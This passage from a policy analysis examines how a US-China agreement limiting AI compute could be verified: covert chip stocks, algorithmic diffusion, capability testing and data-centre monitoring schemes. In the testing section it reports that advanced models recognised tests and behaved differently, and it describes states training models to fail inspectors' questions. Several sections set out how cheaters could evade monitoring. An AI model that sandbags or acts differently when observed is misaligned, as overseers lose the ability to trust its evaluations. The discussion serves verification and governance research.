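If each site has only a 0.1% chance of being found, the chance that at least one is found is about 10%. Dispersal therefore helps the cheater only if it makes each site far harder to find than one large data centre would be. Investigators would have to rely less on satellites and more on chip records and informants, and a single discovery could still lead them to the suppliers and staff of the other sites.

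### Whether a hidden project would come to light later

The median of 1.5 million is an estimate of how many chips China might acquire before a deal begins, and it doesn't account for the chance that someone discovers them later. Members of the AI Futures Project think other governments would very likely find a covert project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents eventually, though they are less sure of this than of other parts of the plan. They are very confident that no such project would remain by 2040, because they expect better lie detectors and ways of checking AI work without exposing its secrets. Team members had different intuitions about covert projects, and they remain substantially uncertain.

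Their confidence depends on having many years to find a secret project. A 20% chance of discovery each year adds up to 89% over ten years, and a 5% chance adds up to 40%. The yearly chance would not stay constant, since a project that has escaped notice for five years is probably well hidden. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that a secret project using the leftover chips would need more than a decade to win a decisive advantage. If it would actually need several years less, the chance of finding it in time is also lower.

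The hidden stock of chips would also shrink as they failed, unless the cheater could replace them. MIRI's researcher expects this to help inspectors, but knows of no good estimate of how quickly chips wear out.

Hiding chips is easiest before an agreement takes effect, because diverting them breaks no rule and nobody is inspecting data centres yet. A government that expects a deal in a year has a strong reason to start setting chips aside, and its rival has a reason to suspect it of doing so. Inspectors in Iraq faced a similar problem, because they began with a declaration that Iraq had written itself. Tracking chips well before a treaty is ready would reduce the problem, and it would not require either government to promise to limit AI.

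### Larger stocks and Chinese chips

The world's stock of chips is growing fast. Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion on AI over three years. If the stock rises from 22 million H100-equivalents to 200 million, as Plan A assumes for 2029, an inspector who consistently misses 0.75% of it will miss 165,000 at the start and 1.5 million at the end. The cheater is no closer to its rivals, because their declared stock has grown just as fast. But it can train a much larger model, which matters if a model's danger depends on its absolute capability.

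If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory after a deal begins, a cheater's hidden stock stays the same or shrinks while declared compute grows, so the cheater's share of the total falls. The AI Futures Project wants the declared projects to keep adding compute partly for this reason. Under a freeze on new chips, the cheater's share would hold steady or fall only as the hidden chips wore out. Better chips pose a separate danger, since hardware that is easy to hide may eventually be powerful enough to train a dangerous model. *Introducing Plan A* gives this as one reason to finish the plan within a few decades.

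Tracking chips through sales records, the method that works best elsewhere, works less well for chips made in China. American officials can ask Nvidia and TSMC who bought their chips, but Chinese companies hold the records for the AI chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes. An agreement would need inspectors inside SMIC's factories, and even they could not realistically count every chip. If a factory made a million chips a year and inspectors could count them to within 2%, up to 20,000 could be diverted each year without causing a clear discrepancy.

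Chinese chips have so far played a small part in training leading models. Of the models that CNAS counted as developed exclusively in China by 2025, only two had been trained on Chinese chips. That may change as production grows, and outsiders already struggle to judge how much compute China will have. In *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), the intelligence company Strider and the think tank SCSP identified more than 750 exaFLOPS (750 × 10^18 operations a second) of projected capacity, well above the official targets. Projected data centres do not always open, so actual capacity could be lower.

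A chip factory would be much harder to hide than a data centre, because it needs rare machines, a steady supply of materials and thousands of trained workers. China would find it easier to under-report what its known factories produced before inspectors arrived, since it would hold the only full record of that output.

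## The spread of algorithmic know-how

Counting chips restrains a cheater only while a dangerous model requires many of them. Under premise 2b, this number will fall as algorithmic efficiency improves. Each improvement then reaches other states through diffusion, the spread of methods, models and know-how from the leader. A hidden stock of chips could therefore become more useful without growing.

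### What spreads easily

Some know-how is easy to copy. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic both built their businesses on it. New training methods can spread the same way. That spread can also hurt a state that cheats on limits, because a method it discovers may leak to its rival.

Other know-how is harder to transfer. The AI Futures Project's examples include huge libraries of training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and earns rewards. A spy could explain how one environment works, but a rival would still have to build thousands. Methods designed for particular chips may need reworking for others, and some methods only help developers with a great deal of compute.

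Much recent progress may be of this less portable kind. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post giving its writer's personal views, argues that most of the gains may have come from better data. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

A follower can get some of the benefit through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with only 3% of the training compute. A state could therefore learn from a rival's expensive data by using the rival's model. Even MIRI's treaty would leave existing models in use.

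### How fast efficiency improves

The most widely used estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate includes only pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and leaves out gains from post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post, lists similar figures, including Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold a year.

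A newer estimate of algorithmic progress is about 6x a year, with a wide range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of capability using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. It estimates how much capability extra compute adds, and credits the rest of the improvement to better methods and data. The weak point is that it estimates the effect of compute from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama family. A simpler check in the appendix gave a median of about 10x, but the individual results ran from 2x to 400x.

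*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) gives the highest of the three estimates, 16x to 60x a year. It tracks the least training compute any model had used to reach each level of ability on a set of ten tests, and measures how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16x a year and a weighted average was 57x.

Matching an existing capability can be faster than developing a new one, because followers know that the goal is possible and can learn from the leader's model. In one comparison of how quickly developers catch up, two models from Alibaba's Qwen family came out about seven and a half months apart, and the later one scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute.

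The method is fragile, since at one ability level it gave a rate of nearly 30,000x a year. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* noted that developers may tune newer models to do well on the tests. Newer models also often use more computing power on each answer, which the training figures leave out. The same critic still thought 3x was too low for catching up, and expected the compute needed to match one Chinese model to fall about thirteenfold in a year. The researcher's own overall guess is 20x, with an 80% range of 2x to 200x. The Epoch AI newsletter's best guess for all training is 10x, with a range of 2x to 50x.

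Which rate matters depends on the cheater's goal. A state that wants to match a rival's existing model can expect something like the catch-up rate. If a treaty has frozen development and the state wants a model better than any in existence, the lower estimates are a better guide, because the state has no leader to copy once it has caught up.

### What this does to a compute limit

Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

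10^26 ÷ g^t

After two years the requirement is 10^26 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, at 3x a year, and 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, at 6x. The table also converts these figures into chips, using the earlier rate of 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP per H100 in 100 days, and shows when the requirement falls below the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

| Yearly gain | FLOP needed after two years | H100s for a 100-day run after two years | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
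|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 9,000 | Never |
| 3x | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,000 | 4.2 |
| 6x | 2.8 × 10^24 | 250 | 2.6 |
| 16x | 3.9 × 10^23 | 36 | 1.7 |
| 60x | 2.8 × 10^22 | 3 | 1.1 |

The 16 H100s that the treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored could train the model in 100 days after almost six years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year, or after about 18 months at 60x a year. The lower rows are less realistic, because a handful of chips might not have enough memory to train the model.

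The calculation also assumes that methods would keep improving at the same speed even if nobody were allowed to use more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. The researchers removed well-known innovations from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same performance. The innovations they tested cut compute needs by less than 10x in total, and they estimated that others contributed less than a further 10x. Combined, these savings are far below the 22,000x efficiency gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

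They attribute most of the missing gain to scale. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of performance, and about 1/29 as much to reach a higher one. On their account, much of the measured progress came from running a few good ideas on more and more compute, so a cap might slow efficiency gains as well as the growth of models.

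This evidence is indirect. According to the newsletter post, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the results rely on extending the trend to 10^23. The experiments also largely leave out better data and post-training. Even a tiny cheating project would use far more compute than the experiments did, since 16 H100s running for 100 days do about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Such a project could already use the big gains from past innovations, so slower progress under a cap would mainly affect innovations not yet discovered.

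### How much compute research needs

Chip controls might also slow the discovery of better methods, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute past discoveries required. Barnett, who also co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated from the original paper the total computation in its experiments and the computing power of the hardware.

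About two-thirds of the innovations used less computing power than 16 H100s, and a similar share used less than 10^22 FLOP. Half would have been possible even with a cap of eight H100s. The transformer's inventors trained their models on one machine with eight chips of a much older type. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American chip export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

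The published experiments leave out failed attempts and later checks that an idea works in a large model, so these innovations took more computing power than the estimates show. The sample excludes post-training and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barnett could not make estimates for papers that reported too little.

Research also requires more and more compute. The computation used per innovation grew about 2.5x a year, and the hardware about 2.1x. If those trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s, so a list that includes work from 2017 probably understates what a future cheater would need. But these researchers had plenty of compute, and a team with less would probably run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

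Neither problem would help inspectors much against a state that had hidden as many chips as estimated earlier. Even 10,000 H100s would be ten times the projected median for 2028. The caps would restrain universities and small companies more.

### Restrictions on research

MIRI's treaty would ban research that makes general AI more capable or efficient, along with research that helps anyone evade inspection. Scher and colleagues argue that a cap on compute would fail without such a ban, partly because algorithmic progress can be sudden. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors could anticipate a steady decline in the compute needed, but might get no warning of a sudden drop like that.

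MIRI has not yet found a workable definition of the research to be banned. One innovation in Barnett's study, FlashAttention, speeds up both the training of a model and its everyday use, so a company could develop something similar in good faith, just to cut its electricity bill. A legal ban would also do little to stop a government from running the forbidden research itself.

Inspectors could instead watch the people most able to do the work. MIRI suggests interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers, and placing American and Chinese auditors inside the companies. The United States already keeps two government inspectors at every nuclear power plant. If losing the top 500 people slowed progress to a third of its speed, as the MIRI researcher quoted earlier guessed, a rate of 3x a year would become about 1.4x a year. The compute needed in the example would then take more than twelve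 years to fall below 10^24 FLOP.

The researcher calls this a gut estimate. It assumes that people still do the research. MIRI's staff thought AI systems were not yet good enough to drive progress. If Amodei is right that they are now good enough, a state could replace some of the watched researchers with copies of an existing model running on hidden chips.

For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the treaty would also list approved methods. Developers would submit their code, and inspectors would treat an unfamiliar technique as evidence of forbidden research. This rule targets the stage when developers test an idea at scale, which Barnett's figures mostly leave out. But a cheater could use chips that nobody monitors, and 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about six days. MIRI's staff suggest that the list could eventually cover all chip use, which would mean inspecting the code of everyone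 who trained even a small model.

Governments could also lower the thresholds each year to keep pace with better methods. If methods improved 3x a year, the limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They say that monitoring these computers might be impossible and would be wrong in any case, and they offer this as a reason to stop the research.

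### Plan A's dilemma

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends publishing most research instead of trying to suppress it. Under this "total research transparency", anyone could read the code and experiments of the leading companies. Model weights and much of the training data would stay in guarded data centres, where a limit of about one megabyte a second on outgoing data would make them hard to steal. At that speed, a one-terabyte file of weights would take nearly twelve days to copy, while a description of a new architecture could leave in under a second.

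Publication would make cheating inside declared data centres harder, because a company could not predict what analyses outsiders would run on its records. Companies would also have less reason to race for new methods that rivals would see immediately. A staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, argues in Planned Obsolescence that publication would make safety rules much easier to write and check. The staff member admits that publication would also nearly wipe out the companies' valuable intellectual property and give away much of the American lead over China. A government worried about relative gains could object to that even if it expected no cheating.

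Publication would also help any covert project. The AI Futures Project very roughly guesses that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency. If researchers worked inside a secure area, with auditors releasing edited reports, it expects 47% to leak, mostly through people remembering ideas when they go home. Keeping researchers on site and cutting off their communications might reduce the figure to 14%.

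How much a cheater gains from those shares depends on how fast the declared projects improve. The table shows the efficiency gain that leaks alone would give the covert project after three years, with each leaked share taken as a share of progress on a logarithmic scale.

| Arrangement | Share leaked | Gain if declared projects improve 6x a year | Gain if they improve 2x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
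| Full transparency | 67% | 37x | 4x |
| Edited reports | 47% | 12.5x | 2.7x |
| Researchers confined on site | 14% | 2.1x | 1.3x |

In this example, slowing the declared projects from 6x to 2x helps more than switching from full transparency to edited reports. This fits the project's own approach of preventing the discovery of dangerous methods. Under Plan A, governments would steer companies towards progress through larger training runs, which are harder to copy in secret.

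In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising early results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let a model learn on the job from little data. The news immediately spreads around the world, and even in the scenario the breakthrough would be "a huge gift" to covert projects. The two presidents agree to a ban after threatening and shouting at each other. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no agreed procedure for making such decisions. A ban after publication also leaves the idea available to any covert project whose researchers have read about it.

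Steering progress towards larger training runs also has a drawback. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* reports a criticism from Tom Davidson, who calls the extra computing power "dry tinder" because companies could quickly use it for research if the agreement collapsed. The paper suggests a version of the agreement that would mainly limit compute instead of algorithms, which it says would be easier to enforce.

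The AI Futures Project accepts the leaks because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. Shared methods would also not make up for a hidden rival's large shortage of compute, though under a halt like the one MIRI proposes, a published breakthrough could still help a covert project overtake the declared ones.

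## Observing what software can do

Counting chips shows how much training a rival could do, but the danger comes from the models that training produces. Dossier's objection to a deal with China was that nobody can see such software from outside (premise 2c). Weapons are easier to watch. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, and instruments thousands of kilometres away can detect an underground nuclear test. A model is a file that its owner can copy to a portable drive. Even an inspector who had the file would need to run the model to learn its abilities, because they can't be read from its billions of weights.

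Cyberweapons are the nearest precedent. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led by researchers at Oxford, think robust agreements against making cyberweapons are infeasible because states can develop and stockpile them in secret. A leading AI model is easier to control in one respect, since training one takes thousands of chips.

### Four things an inspector might want to know

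An inspector might ask whether a model exists, how its owner made it, what it can do, or how people are using it. Each question needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model exist? | Public release, declarations, informants, signs of a large training run | A model trained in secret and used only by its owner |
| How did its owner make it? | Training code, data and logs, checked by repeating parts of the run | Work done on chips that nobody monitors |
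| What can it do? | Tests on the running model | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
| How are people using it? | Records of a data centre's work and traffic | Copies running elsewhere |

Outsiders can sometimes learn of a model's existence without its owner's help, because a company releases it or an informant reports it. Answering the other questions usually requires the owner's cooperation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, warn that finding a data centre falls far short of knowing what it does. Harack and colleagues doubt that spying could give reliable, continuing access to everything a rival's data centres compute.

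Outsiders can learn little about a model's history even when the model is public. If it helps users do something dangerous, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the owner removed its safeguards on purpose or built poor ones.

### Why capability tests are weak evidence between rivals

Governments already test models with the cooperation of the companies that make them. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, examines some before release. Tests between rivals are harder to interpret. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can easily prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but has great difficulty proving that it lacks one. If a model fails to break into a practice network, it may be incapable of it, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, or its owner may have trained it to fail.

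The inspected party also chooses which model to show. Testing a rival's public products would miss a stronger model that the rival uses only internally. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify an AI agreement suggests running the test inside a protected part of a chip that can confirm the weights match those used in training or deployment. This would stop a company from substituting a weaker model, but it would not reveal a model the company never declared. MIRI also warns that today's chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

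A model's abilities depend on the tools and computing time it gets. A model that can run code or search documents can solve problems that it fails when it has to answer straight away. Repeated attempts also help. If a model completes a difficult task in 2% of attempts, an inspector who tries ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no success at all. An owner who tries a hundred times has an 87% chance of at least one success, though the owner must be able to recognise the good result to use it.

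Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and independent testers reported that advanced models had written in their reasoning that a task looked like a test, and that some behaved differently when they noticed. This makes test results harder to interpret even when the developer wants accurate ones. A state facing inspection has a reason to make the problem worse by training its model to do badly on the kinds of question inspectors ask. Inspectors can keep some tests secret, but they would still be testing a model that an adversary had prepared for inspection.

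Tests can prove a breach by showing that a model has a banned ability. But a suspicious government needs proof of compliance, and tests are much weaker at providing that. MIRI's researchers say that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them.

Bessent expected an exchange of testing methods. This would help each government examine its own companies' models, but neither would learn what the other had kept back.

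### Checking the chips' work

The main reply to premise 2c is that inspectors can verify what goes into AI models and how their owners use compute, without measuring capability directly. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a limit on training compute partly because experts don't yet understand AI safety well enough to base the checks on judging whether a model is safe. A compute limit is a crude substitute for that judgement, but the number of chips is finite, so the more chip use inspectors can account for, the less compute is available for cheating.

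Baker and colleagues start with declarations. Anyone who owns or uses a large cluster of AI chips reports what it has and what it runs. The declarations cover the models, data and code, and security technology keeps the contents confidential. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

1. The declared uses are accurate.
2. The declared uses comply with the rules.
3. The declared clusters have no large undeclared uses.
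4. No large undeclared clusters exist.

Together these are enough. If everything declared is accurate and permitted, and nothing large is undeclared, then all large-scale use of compute complies.

If a company declares 10,000 H100s and says they spent a month running a finished chatbot, inspectors could check this by picking some of the chatbot's recorded answers at random, running the declared model on the same questions, and comparing the results. If 1% of the answers had really come from another model, 300 such checks would catch it 95% of the time, however many answers the company had produced. If only 0.01% had, the same checks would catch it 3% of the time. Chips do not always produce identical results twice, so inspectors would have to allow for honest differences. To check a declared training run, they could repeat part of it from a saved copy of the model.

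Inspectors would then test whether the declared model, data and code obey the rules. They would again use capability tests, but they would now know how the company trained the model and that it is the one the company actually uses, so the company could not show them a weaker one. The problems of drawing out hidden abilities would remain.

The inspectors must also check that the chips did nothing else. At the rate used earlier, 10,000 H100s can do about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a month. If 5% of that were unaccounted for, it would come to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the entire training limit in MIRI's draft treaty. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for 97% of the cluster's work, or 99.7% in a cluster ten times as large. Baker and colleagues set out to check much larger uses, involving thousands of chips for several months, partly because small violations are hard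 to tell apart from statistical noise.

Finding undeclared clusters depends on tracing chips and on the satellites and informants described earlier. The scheme is only as strong as its weakest check, because a sensible cheater will choose the violation least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden clusters, the cheater would hide a cluster, and better checks on declarations would not help. A cheater could also combine small breaches of several kinds, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting each threshold lower than the limit the agreement is meant to protect.

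The checks would use up to six largely independent methods: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower schemes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. If three methods each missed a breach 40% of the time, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it about 6% of the time. But the failures may not be independent, since a small, loyal team could defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower scheme.

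### Purpose-built hardware and a shared data centre

A company will not hand its models to a rival's inspectors, and the security risk of giving access is a serious obstacle to any agreement. Harack and colleagues propose a way to check the work without handing over its contents. It needs new, purpose-built verification hardware inside each data centre and a new, neutral data centre that both sides would build and secure together.

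The hardware would record the data centre's traffic as cryptographic fingerprints, short codes that reveal nothing about the data but no longer match it if anyone alters it. When inspectors chose a piece of work to examine, the owner would encrypt the original data and send it to the neutral data centre. Computers there would confirm that it matched the fingerprint, apply the agreed rules and any secret tests, and release only the result. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, this kind of check lets one side be sure that the correct program ran on the correct data while the other keeps the data private.

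Another version would use confidential computing, a feature of some leading AI chips that can run code both sides have agreed on, using private data, and certify the result. Both sides would then have to trust the chips, but according to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Recording devices can be much simpler, so the two sides could make them together in older factories.

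The Oxford team deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. It assumed that companies can spread training over many small data centres with little loss, that methods may improve quickly, and that armies and spies will use AI for secret work. Its scheme covers data centres, but for weapons that carry their own AI, the team expects detailed rules to remain very hard to verify even after five years of serious effort.

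*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) contains a schematic design for one such recorder, which would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world. It would help inspectors check that declarations are accurate and complete. They would need other tools to decide whether the declared work obeys the rules.

### What exists today

Governments do not yet have a system that could verify a limit on data-centre computing. Some parts of one are available now.

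| Method | State of development | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, interviews, whistleblowers | Usable with little preparation | Short |
| Monitoring power and chip activity | Works with a cooperative owner | Unclear for a dishonest one |
| Recorders added to data centres | Designs and early research | Months for the devices at best, a few years for a full system |
| Metering built into chips | No working prototypes | About 5.5 to 8 years |

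The last figure combines two estimates from Ansari (2026), *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates the readiness of 20 proposed methods. Development would take between 18 months and four years, and getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. Ansari finds that the methods most useful for a treaty are also the least mature. They could arrive too late, because the plan depends on a handful of companies dominating chip production, which may not last. He also argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as inspectors would notice the tampering, a standard he draws from IAEA verification.

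Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use, but in data centres that were not trying to fool it. Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false. If 10 of every 1,000 jobs were hidden training and the software misclassified 5% of jobs of each kind, it would flag nine or ten of the hidden jobs and about 50 legitimate ones, so only about one alarm in six would be real.

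Researchers have begun to test harder cases. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip can show that the chip is doing the work its owner declared. The measurements used sensors from Amodo Design, which builds verification tools and so has an interest in their adoption. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* asks companies and governments which claims they most want to check, because some tools can verify only one kind of claim. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include scholars from both countries, considers how to turn broad goals into claims that inspectors can check.

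Governments also have a cruder option, which is to have chips switched off. Under MIRI's draft treaty, if inspectors could not gain enough assurance about some chips, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. This is far easier than checking which program a machine is running. But everything useful the chips could have done is lost, so this option suits a halt better than a limit that lets commercial AI continue.

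Current diplomacy has not reached this stage. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the dialogue and incident channel agreed in September have no verification mechanisms. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the channel was not yet operating in mid-November.

### What would remain unseen

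Even a complete version of the Baker or Oxford scheme would miss some improvements made after training. A company can give a finished model better tools or train it further on a specialised task, often with far less compute than the original run. A hundred H100s running for a week do about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the scale Baker and colleagues aim to monitor. MIRI's treaty would require approval for a run of that size, but to enforce this, its inspectors would first have to find the run.

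Copied weights are another gap. If a state trained a model legally before a limit took effect, there would be no new training run to detect when it used a hidden copy, and a few copies could run on modest hardware. Baker and colleagues concede that a leading model may not need large-scale use to be dangerous. MIRI thinks monitoring every copy may be possible if developers keep the weights secure in a small number of data centres, but that does not help with copies that have already left those centres. Consumer graphics chips make detection harder because the most powerful are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, according to Harack and colleagues. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of methods for tracking chips, leaves open whether consumer chips could be used to break an agreement.

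Research done by AI systems may be the hardest activity to recognise. A model that writes code and analyses experiments does much the same kind of computation as one answering customers' questions. Inspectors could confirm which model was running and how much compute it used, but they would have to read samples of its work to know whether it was designing a successor. A useful discovery might fill only a page or two, and could be tested on chips that nobody monitors.

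Faster research would also give a cheater more ways to evade inspections. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a blog post about quick ways to check that chips are only running finished models, reported that no prototype was accurate enough, though its author later became more hopeful. The post also warned that AI-driven research might defeat such checks. Baker and colleagues do not expect to prevent the spread of any particular capability indefinitely. They want verification to cover the most advanced models so governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before others acquire them.

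## Why states refuse the inspections that would catch cheating

Most checks inside a data centre need the owner's consent. A government that is keeping the rules may still refuse them, because inspectors looking for a secret AI project could also learn how the country's best laboratories work or which of its computers serve the army. A critic of AI limits can therefore accept that inspectors would catch cheating and still doubt that any government would let them in. Better detection methods would not remove this doubt if they needed the same access.

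### Too little transparency or too much

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often prefer an agreement that leaves them in the same relative position and saves both of them money. Yet they hardly ever make one. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, only partly accounts for this, because a state can prove its compliance by giving the other side enough access to its territory.

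"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" argues that an agreement must be transparent enough for the monitoring state to catch cheating, but must also keep the inspected state secure. If the monitoring state learns too much, it may do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

Their model shows how much detection the transparency requirement demands. In simplified notation, and leaving out the weight that states give to the future, a state has no reason to cheat when

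[s + d(1 − s)] × R ≥ sG − c

Here s is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. R is the reward for keeping the deal, G is the gain from successful arming, and c is its cost. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, either because its new weapons become obvious or because monitors find the work. The right side is what it can expect to gain.

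Suppose s is 10%, R is 10 and c is 1. If successful arming is worth 30, monitors need only an 11% chance of detection in each period. The figure rises to 44% if arming is worth 60, and to 89% if it is worth 100. Suppose also that any inspections with more than a 50% chance of detection would expose the inspected state to attack. A deal is then still possible in the first two cases but not in the third.

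Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would be possible however great the temptation to cheat. Even a rival that could arm very quickly would gain nothing by cheating on a perfectly monitored deal, because the other side would know at once and respond just as it would have without one. This challenges the objection's conclusion that obeying a limit is worse than having none. But it assumes that complying does not slow a state's response, and a government that had closed its AI projects might need longer to respond than one that had kept them running.

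### Iraq, the naval treaties and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept obstructing inspectors even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived and to question the office that ran his personal security, because the same office had hidden weapons work. Almost all the obstruction involved such sites. But Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so some of the secrecy may also have been meant to help it cheat later.

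Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. Governments knew they might miss some extra tonnage but thought it would matter little. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors.

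Britain opposed inspections partly because its own stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The Admiralty thought the shortage was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know about it. If the French had found out, they might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to help defend them against Germany.

Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count launchers without inspectors. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided that it could not allow Soviet inspectors the same freedom in its own factories. It later proposed continuous monitoring of a single production site, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted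 ones.

Soviet leaders changed their minds too, after concluding that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. The sensor fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well because it made inspections safer, but the Soviet change fits less well because the secrets were the same and the leaders judged them differently.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This shows the problem arises in important cases, but not that it decided every negotiation.

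### How data centres compare with other technologies

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies this argument to AI in *Proving the Negative* (2026), using two properties of technology that Vaynman studied with Tristan Volpe. A technology is distinguishable if outsiders can tell its military use from its civilian use. It is integrated if armies and businesses use it widely, so that an inspector who examines one use is likely to see others. Inspectors need more access when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and that access does more harm when the technology is more integrated.

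| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | What else would inspectors see? | What states have agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Yes | Little | Limits that satellites can check |
| Nuclear plants | Often not | Little outside the nuclear industry | Regular inspections |
| Warships | Yes | Other work in the shipyards | Limits without inspectors |
| Biotechnology | Often not | Commercial and medical secrets | A weapons ban without inspectors |
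| AI data centres | The building is visible, but not what its chips are doing | Commercial, military and intelligence work | No limits yet |

Biotechnology is a discouraging comparison for AI inspections. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may contain trade secrets. Daley adds that talks on inspections for biological weapons failed partly because of ordinary political disputes, including one over export controls.

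He places large AI data centres "uneasily between" missiles and biotechnology. The centres are big and need a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers, spies and soldiers. To check that a training run stayed under a limit, inspectors might ask for chip inventories and network traffic records. They could learn from these how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

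The problem varies with what an agreement forbids. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing bomb material, which requires a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into weapons, which a state could do at any of its military bases. Limits on large training runs resemble the ban on production. A ban on using AI to improve weapons would require inspecting many more sensitive places.

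Inspections reveal less about a state with a free press and privately owned sites, because outsiders already know more about it. This suggests that China has more to fear from inspections than the United States does, although American companies also do secret work for their government.

Negotiators can exempt the most sensitive sites from inspection. The 2015 Iran deal provided for thorough checks of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested the kind of explosives a nuclear bomb needs. A similar AI agreement would open commercial data centres to inspectors but not military ones, so a cheater would know to put a secret project in a military one.

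### Three inspections or seven

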